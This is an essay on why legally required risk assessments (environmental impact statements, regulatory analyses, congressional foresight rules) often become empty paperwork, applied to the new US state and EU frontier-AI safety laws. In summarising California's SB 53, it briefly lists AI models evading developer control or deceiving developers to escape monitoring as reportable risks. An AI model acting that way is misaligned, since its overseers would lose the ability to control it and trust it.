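# Why legal duties to anticipate technology risk go unheeded, and what this means for AI

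## Laws that require risks to be studied in advance

Before a US federal agency approves a large dam, it must write an environmental impact statement (EIS). The statement describes the dam's probable effects on the river, the fish, the farmland behind it and the towns below it. It also compares the dam with alternatives, always including not building it. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, answers them in a final version, and then decides. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, created this requirement, which also applies to highways, drilling leases and forest plans.

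An environmental impact statement (EIS) is produced under a forward-looking duty, which is a legal duty to study and state risks before acting. Legislators tend to choose such duties when they are unsure what a project or technology will do and want neither to ban it nor to allow it without scrutiny. In 2025 and 2026, laws in California, New York and Illinois and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act extended such duties to the companies that build the most capable AI models. The older duties have existed for half a century, long enough to check how often people comply on paper without changing what they do, and which designs worked better.

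### The main families

NEPA's core passage requires agencies to prepare a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The statement must cover the foreseeable effects, the harms the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives, the trade-off between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would permanently commit. In 2023 Congress limited most statements to 150 pages and unusually complex ones to 300, and gave agencies two years to finish.

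Regulatory impact analysis (RIA) serves the same purpose for rules as the EIS does for projects. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is the basis of the present system. As issued, it requires a full analysis, including alternatives, for rules likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. Both orders are instructions from a president to subordinates, and the 1993 order states that it gives nobody a right to sue. The European Commission has written impact assessments since 2003 for proposals with significant economic, social or environmental effects. An internal body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reads the drafts and can send them back.

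Foresight provisions are looser. They require a legislature or government to study long-term developments in general, rather than a particular project or rule. Since the 1970s, the rules of the US House of Representatives have required its standing committees to undertake "futures research and forecasting" on matters within their jurisdiction. Finland's government sends its parliament a report on the future once each term.

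The last group of laws puts the duty on companies. Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that holds more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must file a risk management plan with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), including an estimate of how far the worst plausible release would reach. The AI laws belong to this group because they require private firms to produce the assessment. These firms have a commercial interest in the result, but a government agency that wants to build a dam also has an interest in the result of its own assessment, so the two differ less than they seem to.

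### The parts of a duty

All of these duties have the same six parts, though drafters sometimes say almost nothing about one of them. The parts are the trigger, which is the legal test for whether the duty applies to a given case; who writes the assessment; what it must contain; who, if anyone, reviews it; what consequences, if any, the author faces for a bad one; and what legal bearing the finished document has on the decision.

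| Part | EIS for a dam | RIA for a US rule | Risk plan for a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Major federal action with significant effects | Large yearly effect on the economy | Listed chemicals above a set quantity |
| Author | The agency in charge | The agency writing the rule | The plant's operator |
| Content | Effects and alternatives | Costs, benefits and alternatives | Accident history, worst-case release, prevention and emergency programs |
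| Reviewer | The public, other agencies, courts | A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs | The EPA |
| Consequence of a bad report | A court can set the approval aside | The White House office can return the rule | The EPA can seek fines |
| Effect on the decision | The agency must consider the statement and stays free to choose | The agency must find that benefits justify costs, where the law lets it | The operator must run the prevention program |

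The bottom row distinguishes procedural from substantive duties, which is the distinction that matters most for the rest of the subject. A procedural duty requires the duty-holder only to study and disclose, while a substantive duty also limits what the duty-holder may decide. NEPA is procedural, so an agency may build a dam even after honestly reporting that it will wipe out a fishery.

Both kinds of rule halted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. In 1972 a federal court stopped construction because the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility building the dam, had not completed an adequate EIS. The Authority wrote one, and in 1973 the court let work resume. That same year a biologist found a small fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river the reservoir would flood. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the nearly finished dam under the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies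 to destroy the critical habitat of a listed species even if they have completed an adequate EIS. The EIS requirement had delayed the dam by less than two years, while the substantive rule blocked it outright until Congress exempted it in 1979 and the Authority filled the reservoir.

Procedural duties can still have some effect. Delay is expensive, publicity can be embarrassing, and an official who has to list alternatives may notice a better one. But unlike a substantive limit, a procedural duty depends on people reacting to the document.

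### Four ways a duty goes unheeded

Complaints that "nobody complies" with a forward-looking duty run together four different failures, and each needs its own evidence.

The most obvious failure is when the duty-holder produces no assessment at all. To show this, a researcher needs lists of the cases in which the law required an assessment and of the assessments that exist. This is fairly easy for dams, because approvals are public. It is much harder when only the duty-holder knows that an assessment is required, or when the assessment goes to a government office under seal, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was ever sent.

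Someone who owes a duty to study risks can also avoid it by keeping a case outside its scope. An agency can split one large project into several small ones, or find that the effects are not "significant", and then it owes no environmental impact statement. Counting finished statements will not reveal this, because every project the duty covers has one. Better evidence comes from how often agencies decide not to assess, what reasons they give, whether cases bunch just below the threshold, and whether harms later turn up in projects that escaped study.

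Statements can also be boilerplate, text so general that it would fit any other case equally well. One test is to remove the proper names and see whether a reader can still tell which project the statement is about. Software can run a similar check on many reports by comparing their wording. Another test is to compare the forecasts with what happened some years later. A forecast that no outcome could have contradicted was empty when the agency wrote it. Length is poor evidence either way, since a report can run to several hundred pages without making a single numerical forecast.

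Finally, a decision-maker may disregard a sound report. This failure is the hardest to prove, because an official who goes ahead despite a warning may have weighed the loss of a fishery against flood protection and chosen the dam. To establish whether the report was disregarded, researchers need earlier designs, internal memos or interviews that show what the decision-maker intended before the assessment and what changed afterward. If engineers drop the worst proposals early because they know an EIS would expose them, the duty has worked, but researchers will find no record of it.

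These failures need different remedies. Heavier fines for missing reports would not affect projects that were never required to file one, and an outside reviewer may improve a report without changing the decision.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", who train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

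The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm that builds up through many small incidents, however large the total.

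A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, its policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. (The statute's own term is "frontier AI framework".) The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten matters. Among them are:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow;
- the review of both before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
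- the use of outside assessors;
- the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
- the risk that a model in internal use gets around its overseers.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

SB 53 does not set a level of acceptable risk. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, the duty is procedural. But a developer must also "comply with" its framework and can be fined for violating it. The state can therefore enforce whatever limit a company has written for itself, until the company changes it.

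A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and safeguards, and a system card that contains the required information satisfies the requirement. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

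Some of the most important risks arise before a model is released, while the company's own staff and systems are using it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer sent a careful summary, boilerplate, or nothing.

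Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and any harm caused when a catastrophic risk materializes. It also covers cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke this behavior, deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Although these reports are made after the fact, they can be used to check the earlier risk assessments. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

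The statute also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers are also forbidden from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The penalty clause names only large developers and sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, which only the Attorney General can seek. Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

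Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do. The legislature found the same, and added that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify their claims. The law provides less fully for the verification. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it requires nobody to review the frameworks, the transparency reports or the internal-use summaries. Singer and colleagues expect California to settle how detailed the frameworks must be while implementing the law. That seems right, and it means that the statute alone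 does not show how demanding the law will be.

California has since begun to build a supply of outside reviewers. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### The EU, New York and Illinois

The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to assess and mitigate those risks. Providers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show compliance, and those that decline must show compliance some other way. Under the safety chapter, signatories must write a framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the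 model reaches the market. Every signatory must study four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also agree to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The Code goes further than SB 53 in limiting the decision to proceed with a model. Signatories promise to proceed only if they find the model's systemic risks acceptable, though they write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves. The Act's duties on these providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

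New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 placed a substantive duty on developers not to deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 replaced that text with a near copy of SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), still differs from California's law in some ways. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer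 handles each topic, a phrase that SB 53 lacks. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and they need the state's agreement to set their own schedule for internal-use summaries. New York also creates an office for the law within its Department of Financial Services and lets it write rules, so the office could later specify what "in detail" means.

Illinois has stronger requirements for independent review than the other two states. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, beginning with disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection, and the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. From then on, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.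 Under the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents, though the developer may make them read the documents on its premises and restrict their notes. They must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions. Because the audit covers only compliance with the statute, an auditor could pass a company that faithfully follows a weak framework. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which only the Attorney General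 can pursue.

*Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three states and finds a common core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in it. Agreement among legislators is some evidence that the design is politically workable. It is little evidence that the design works, since these laws borrow heavily from one another and only California's was in force during 2026.

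As of early December 2026, no federal law displaces any of the three state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a single act of Congress could end much of the arrangement. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, credits the order with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois. In Congress, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while turning much of the three states' regime into federal law. A Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September, in *Senate AI bill would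 let Washington block unsafe models*, would also override state laws, but it would go well beyond disclosure by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but any bill they pass next year must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

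## Why a vague report often costs its author less than a candid one

An agency that wants to build a dam, or a company that wants to release a model, has some choice about how to write its assessment. A candid report names the risks the author found, estimates how likely they are and states what the author does not know. A vague report touches on the same subjects but makes no claims that a reader could later check. Both may satisfy the letter of the law, and the vague one often causes its author less trouble.

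### The duty-holder's choice

Suppose that a duty-holder cares only about its own costs and benefits. It will then write the candid report only if

***p* × *F* + *B* > *C* + *E***

The left side is what the author gains by being candid, and the right side is what the author loses. Both are measured relative to a vague report, which the formula assumes is no burden to write.

| Term | Meaning | Legal features that move it |
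|---|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that someone catches a vague report and the author pays for it | Publication, outside review, definite standards for content, a right to sue |
| *F* | The penalty | The size of the fine, a court's power to halt the project |
| *B* | The report's value to its author | Legal protection or quicker approval for those who report well |
| *C* | The cost of finding out | The depth of study the law demands, deadlines, shared data and test methods |
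| *E* | The expected cost of having bad news on record: delay, lawsuits, lost support | Confidentiality, redaction, limits on what the author may do after a bad finding |

Publishing a report does little to raise *p* unless somebody reads it and the legal standard is definite enough for a report to fail. If a law requires a company to say only whether and how it manages a risk, a few general sentences may be enough to comply, however many people read them.

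*E* is the chance that a study finds something bad, multiplied by the loss that finding would cause the author. Substantive limits increase that loss, because an honest finding can then end the project. A dam's builders have little reason to survey a river closely if one rare fish would stop construction, as the snail darter did at Tellico. Legislators can make candor safer for the author by passing a purely procedural law, but then the findings may change nothing.

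The duty-holder can also study the risk properly and publish something vague. It then incurs *C* and keeps what it learned, but avoids *E*. Candor is then in its interest only if *p* × *F*, plus the part of *B* that comes from publishing rather than from knowing, exceeds *E*. This probably describes the large AI developers better, since they test their models for their own purposes anyway.

SB 53's ban on false statements does not fully prevent vague reporting, because vague text contains little that could be false. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith may even favor companies that never run a test, since they can plead good faith more easily than companies that run it and keep quiet about it.

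### SB 53's maximum fine against a developer's revenue

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report that relies on a person familiar with the matter. That is about $75,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), so the same penalty equals about eight minutes of its revenue. The two companies have counted revenue differently in the past, but no accounting rule would make the penalty equal to weeks of revenue.

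If, for illustration, the state had a one-in-five chance of catching a vague report and imposing the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $200,000. Leaving *B* aside, candor would save the company money only if finding out and having bad news on record together cost less than that. If the bad news led to a one-week delay of a product that brings in a tenth of OpenAI's revenue, the company would forgo about $76 million in sales. At the same odds of detection, the fine would have to be about $380 million to outweigh that loss.

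Lost sales overstate what a delay costs, because some customers will buy a week later and because revenue is not profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in its $17 billion quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. But even if the true cost were a fiftieth of the lost sales, it would be $1.5 million, which is more than the maximum fine would be if detection were certain.

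California's legislators considered heavier penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That is a little over two hours of OpenAI's revenue. SB 1047, a predecessor that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's limits as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the fines could have reached $50 million and then $150 million. Such penalties grow with the project, so they avoid the problem that a fixed fine matters less as a company grows. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in a year, so the same $1 million equaled more than half an hour of revenue when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

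### What a single fine leaves out

A company that writes a vague report may face several fines. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) lists four kinds of violation under SB 53: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own framework. The penalty clause has no rule for counting a violation that continues. If a court treated each day of an inadequate framework as a separate violation, a year of violations could cost $365 million, still less than four days of OpenAI's revenue.

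Other laws add to *F*. New York and Illinois have similar penalties, so from 2028 a company could be fined in all three states for the same weak framework. The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of revenue. A publicly traded company can also be liable to its investors for misleading statements about its risks.

Employees mainly affect *p*, because they can compare a report with what the company knew when it wrote it. The law firm Steptoe points out that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, which should make some of them more willing to speak. Customers can raise *B*. If a bank or hospital asks for detailed test results before buying a model, a candid report can help the developer win the sale.

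Either kind of report could damage a developer's reputation. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. A 0.1% fall in that valuation would be $1.25 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum fine. The company might lose that much if an evasive report were exposed, but it might also lose that much if it stated candidly that its new model could help someone build a pathogen. Which expected loss is larger depends on whether investors and customers punish concealment more than bad news, and on how often concealment comes to light. So the 13-minute figure shows only that SB 53's fine is too small to settle the choice by itself, and that a developer that writes candidly must have other reasons.

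### Empty reports without a calculating author

The inequality describes an author who compares two possible reports and chooses the one that would harm them less. Several older theories don't assume that authors make this comparison, and they predict different responses to a heavier fine.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain why organizations keep so many offices, policies and procedures that hardly affect daily work. They argue that laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organization looks like, and that an organization gains legitimacy and resources by looking that way, whether or not its procedures achieve anything. When the procedures conflict with the work, comparing the two closely would only put the inconsistencies on public record. Organizations therefore "decouple" them. They keep the procedures on display,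 let staff work as the job requires, and avoid measuring the difference. Meyer and Rowan cite hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement. Inspections still take place, but as ceremony. Staff don't have to lie for this to work. They assume that their colleagues act in good faith, and they often work hard behind the scenes to make things go well.

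If this is right, companies in an industry will publish increasingly similar risk reports while their practices differ, and the reports will omit the numbers that would show how well each company performs. A heavier fine would produce a bigger compliance department and a longer report. Decoupling should be weaker where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast a car, which customers and governments can inspect, with a high school graduate, whom they cannot so easily discredit. AI models fall between the two, because outsiders can test a released model but not one that a company uses only in-house. The article offers propositions and illustrations but no measurements, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses to check than as proof.

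Lauren Edelman applied a similar idea to law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but did not clearly define discrimination. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), which summarizes Edelman's 1992 article, organizations work out for themselves what compliance means when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedure and is weakly enforced. Employers created new offices and positions, and the responses that survived legal challenge spread to other employers. In a 1999 study of grievance procedures, Edelman and two coauthors argued that courts may come to accept such procedures as evidence of compliance, however little they reduce discrimination, though some courts still hold the employer liable.

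In the inequality, *p* falls over time because officials start to judge an industry by its own habits. SB 53 has all three of Edelman's features, if a $1 million maximum penalty counts as weak enforcement. It may also have started closer to the industry's own habits than the Civil Rights Act did, since its drafters wrote into law much of what the leading developers already claimed to do. Edelman's theory implies that the standards officials accept in the first few years will matter more than the fines they impose later.

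Other research on civil rights law gives some reason to think that inspections can change what employers do. *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, by Kalev and Dobbin, compared lawsuits with compliance reviews, in which government officials examine an employer's practices. The reviews appeared better at producing lasting change, though their effect depended on the regulatory climate. The inequality cannot account for such a difference, because it treats a guaranteed fine of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine as equal. An employer that expects a visit may reorganize in ways that an employer worried about a lawsuit does not. Risk reports may be harder to review, however, because a forecast is harder to check than a hiring record.

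Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) is about plans for disasters that nobody involved has experienced: mail delivery after a nuclear war, the evacuation of Long Island after a reactor accident, the recovery of 10 million gallons of oil from the sea. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" and argues that organizations use them to persuade the public that experts have a dangerous system under control. Guillén's (2001) review of the book highlights how planners made uncertainty look like an ordinary, acceptable risk by likening the unknown disaster to a familiar one. An electrical utility with long experience of storms, for example, would adapt its storm plan to a nuclear accident.

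In such cases *C* is practically infinite, because no budget can buy experience of a nuclear war. A heavier fine cannot produce knowledge that does not exist, and may only make the fantasy more elaborate. The resulting plan can still be detailed. The Postal Service's plan laid out lines of command, transport and who would replace staff who died. In the early 1980s members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read the letters. Such a plan might pass a check for boilerplate, since its details are specific and only its premise is absurd. Some authors don't even write their own details, as when oil companies copied their spill plans. Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke wavers over whether fantasy documents have no effect or make disasters more likely by lowering vigilance. Guillén suspects the latter but thinks the book needed better support for it. Clarke wants experts to admit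 what they cannot control. A law could encourage that by accepting "we do not know" as a compliant answer, provided the author explains what it tried.

David Collingridge, of Aston University in England, described a related problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive. In the inequality, *C* falls as experience accumulates, while *E* rises with the money and habits that depend on the technology, so the two may never be low at the same time. Early reports are therefore likely to be honest but uninformative, and later ones well informed but guarded.

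Collingridge advised keeping technologies flexible and learning from small, reversible steps. This suggests that a forward-looking duty should require repeated assessments instead of a single large one. SB 53, which requires a report on each new model and a yearly review, follows this advice better than a typical EIS, which is prepared once, before construction.

### Readers with something to lose

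The duty to produce an emergency plan had a large effect on the Shoreham Nuclear Power Station on Long Island, even though the owner's evacuation plan may have been a fantasy. Clarke and Perrow used Shoreham as a case of an organization justifying a complex system, to itself and to others, with plans based on little or no experience. But the plant could not operate without a workable emergency plan, which gave its opponents a way to challenge it. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no evacuation could succeed and refused to take part. New York State supported the county, and the finished plant never entered commercial service.

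McCubbins, Noll and Weingast made a general argument of this kind in a 1987 article, which Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* summarizes. Legislators know less about an agency's plans than the agency does, and supervising it constantly would take too many resources. If they require the agency to collect and publish information before it acts, people with a stake in the outcome will do much of the monitoring. For example, a fishing club might read the draft EIS for a dam and complain to its representative or go to court, taking on part of the enforcement. *The Political Economy of Law*, which the three wrote under the joint name McNollgast, describes the method behind such arguments as sequential game theory, in which each player anticipates the next one's move. An agency that expects the club's complaint may drop its worst option before it publishes anything.

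On this account, no one has to want a good report. Outsiders raise *p* and add political trouble to *F*, and they can use even a poor report, because a fishing club that finds no chapter on fish knows where to look. If the theory is right, procedural duties should work best where affected groups are organized, can see the report in time and can act on it.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast go further and claim that legislators can design procedures to favor the groups they want to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tests this "deck-stacking" thesis on a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, pays physicians. After public comment, the agency in charge responded more to physicians who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This result counts against the thesis and fits the simpler idea that procedures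 alert people who are about to lose something. Here, those people belonged to a well-organized profession and had a definite sum at stake.

Reports on catastrophic AI risk have few readers with a definite loss at stake. Nearly everyone is a potential victim, but hardly anyone expects to be harmed next year. The most likely readers are researchers, journalists, advocacy groups, rival companies and the developers' own staff. Under SB 53, an outsider who finds an empty passage in a framework can publicize it or write to the Attorney General, whereas a fishing club that finds one in an environmental impact statement can often sue.

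## Foresight duties on legislatures and governments

A fishing club can sue over a poor environmental impact statement because NEPA specifies the document, the agency that must write it and the decision it must precede. Foresight provisions usually leave out at least one of these. Many also put the duty on a legislature, and only the legislature itself can enforce it.

### The House rule of 1974

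In 1973 the US House of Representatives appointed a select committee under Richard Bolling of Missouri to redesign its committee system. According to Mackenzie's *Congressional Reform in the Post-War Era* (2006), the plan threatened so many committee leaders and lobbyists that the House rejected it and passed a milder substitute. The foresight provision dates from the same reform. As Lanouette quoted it in *National Journal* in July 1978, the rule required committees to "undertake futures research and forecasting" on matters in their jurisdictions "on a continuing basis". Chairmen who had just fought off a threat to those jurisdictions could accept this requirement.

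For a few years the rule had visible effects. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members and committees, set up a Futures Research Group in 1975. By 1978 more than half of all congressional offices were sending requests to its five analysts. The group suggested witnesses and questions for "foresight" hearings on subjects including small business, aging and water. It also wrote what Lanouette calls the first "impact forecast", for a committee report on a bill to encourage generating electricity alongside industrial steam. Representative Butler Derrick of South Carolina wanted such a forecast in every bill that a committee sent to the floor, but the proposal never became law.

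Interested members also formed a Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which had 70 members by 1978. It ran a newsletter and monthly dinners with speakers such as the anthropologist Margaret Mead. At the June 1978 dinner, Alice Rivlin, director of the Congressional Budget Office, summarized what 16 earlier speakers had predicted and asked what Congress should do. Just then the bells rang for an appropriations vote, and some members left to vote.

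Lanouette also found resistance from a few chairmen, who wanted reports only on emerging issues they already thought important, or kept the reports from their colleagues. Anne Cheatham, who ran the Clearinghouse, thought federal officials avoided honest forecasts when they testified "for fear that they'll be told to fix it, or else." This is the *E* in the earlier inequality, the downside of having bad news on record.

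The activity faded in the 1980s. In September 1980 House committees were asked to name the big issues they expected in the coming decade. The answers took more than two years to collect and compile, according to a profile of the Clearinghouse, *Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future* (2002), so the Congress that had asked for them ended before they were ready. The House Energy and Commerce Committee was still interested enough in 1983 to publish a history of congressional foresight. By that summer, according to the same profile, the Clearinghouse had sponsored three foresight bills, none of which passed. One, introduced by Representative Al Gore, would have set up an Office of Critical Trends Analysis to study trends over the next 20 years and how government policies affected them. *Foresight*, a 2020 post from First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, notes that a list of foresight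 efforts in the legislative branch stops in the mid-1980s, while the examples from the executive branch are much more recent. The Clearinghouse closed in the 1990s.

The rule is still in force, but its wording is weaker. Under the current U.S. *Rules of the House of Representatives*, each standing committee except Appropriations "shall review and study on a continuing basis" a list of subjects, ending with "future research and forecasting on subjects within its jurisdiction". The rule no longer includes the verb "undertake", so, read literally, it lets a committee comply by reviewing other people's forecasts.

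The House rule does not require a specific document, set a deadline or provide money. It also gives nobody a way to complain, because courts generally leave the House to apply its own rules, and a member who wanted to object on the floor would have no missing report to point to. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate either, because the rule doesn't specify what committees must do. A single hearing with "future" in its title might count as compliance, and so might a staff member reading a report.

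The House has written a firmer duty into the same clause. By March 1 of each new Congress, most standing committees must adopt an oversight plan in a public meeting and send it to two other committees. The rule lists what the plan must contain, such as programs whose legal authority has lapsed, but the list does not include forecasting. One of the receiving committees must report on all the plans by April 15. From 1995 to 1999, the House would not consider a committee's funding until the committee had submitted its plan.

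Another reform of 1974 shows what a firmer duty can achieve. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Reflections on Federal Foresight Initiatives in the 1970s* (2016), a memoir by a participant, points to the Congressional Budget Office's economic outlooks and its cost estimates for proposed laws. These are forecasts, though nobody called them foresight at the time. Professionals write them, they have a fixed place in the budget process, and Congress still uses them. The memoir also credits Rivlin and others with making the office independent and respected, so the design may not fully explain its success.

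### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress already had an office that could have done the committees' forecasting, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In the 1960s, members had complained that they depended on the executive branch for scientific advice. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees too often heard from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created OTA to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

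The Act opens by finding it essential that the consequences of technology "be anticipated, understood, and considered" in public policy "to the fullest extent possible" (US Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose*). But it asks less of Congress, which is to use the information "whenever appropriate, as one factor" in its deliberations. Committees did not have to request studies, and Congress did not have to wait for a study before acting on a bill.

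*The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history from the Congressional Research Service, describes who could start a study at the office (OTA). The chair of any committee could request one, either alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board, which had six senators and six representatives divided equally between the parties, could also request one, and the director could begin one after consulting the board. An ordinary member had to persuade one of these people. OTA's reports laid out options but did not recommend a policy.

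OTA issued about 750 publications in a little over two decades, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to about $22 million in 1995, when it had 190 employees, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service (AIP). That year the new Republican majority wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative branch's $2.4 billion budget, and closing OTA would supply about a ninth of that.

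The House first voted to move the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to CRS with $15 million, according to *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), a report from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. In the Senate, Ernest Hollings tried to save the office but lost 54 to 45. House and Senate negotiators then agreed to abolish it. The law establishing OTA is still in place, but the office has not existed since early 1996.

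Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the bill, conceded that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that CRS and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could do the same work. A Senate subcommittee chairman had raised the same complaint in 1979. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that CRS was busy answering members' questions. In 2006 Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, added that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, usually produce a consensus recommendation, while many members want the options and their drawbacks so they can choose for themselves.

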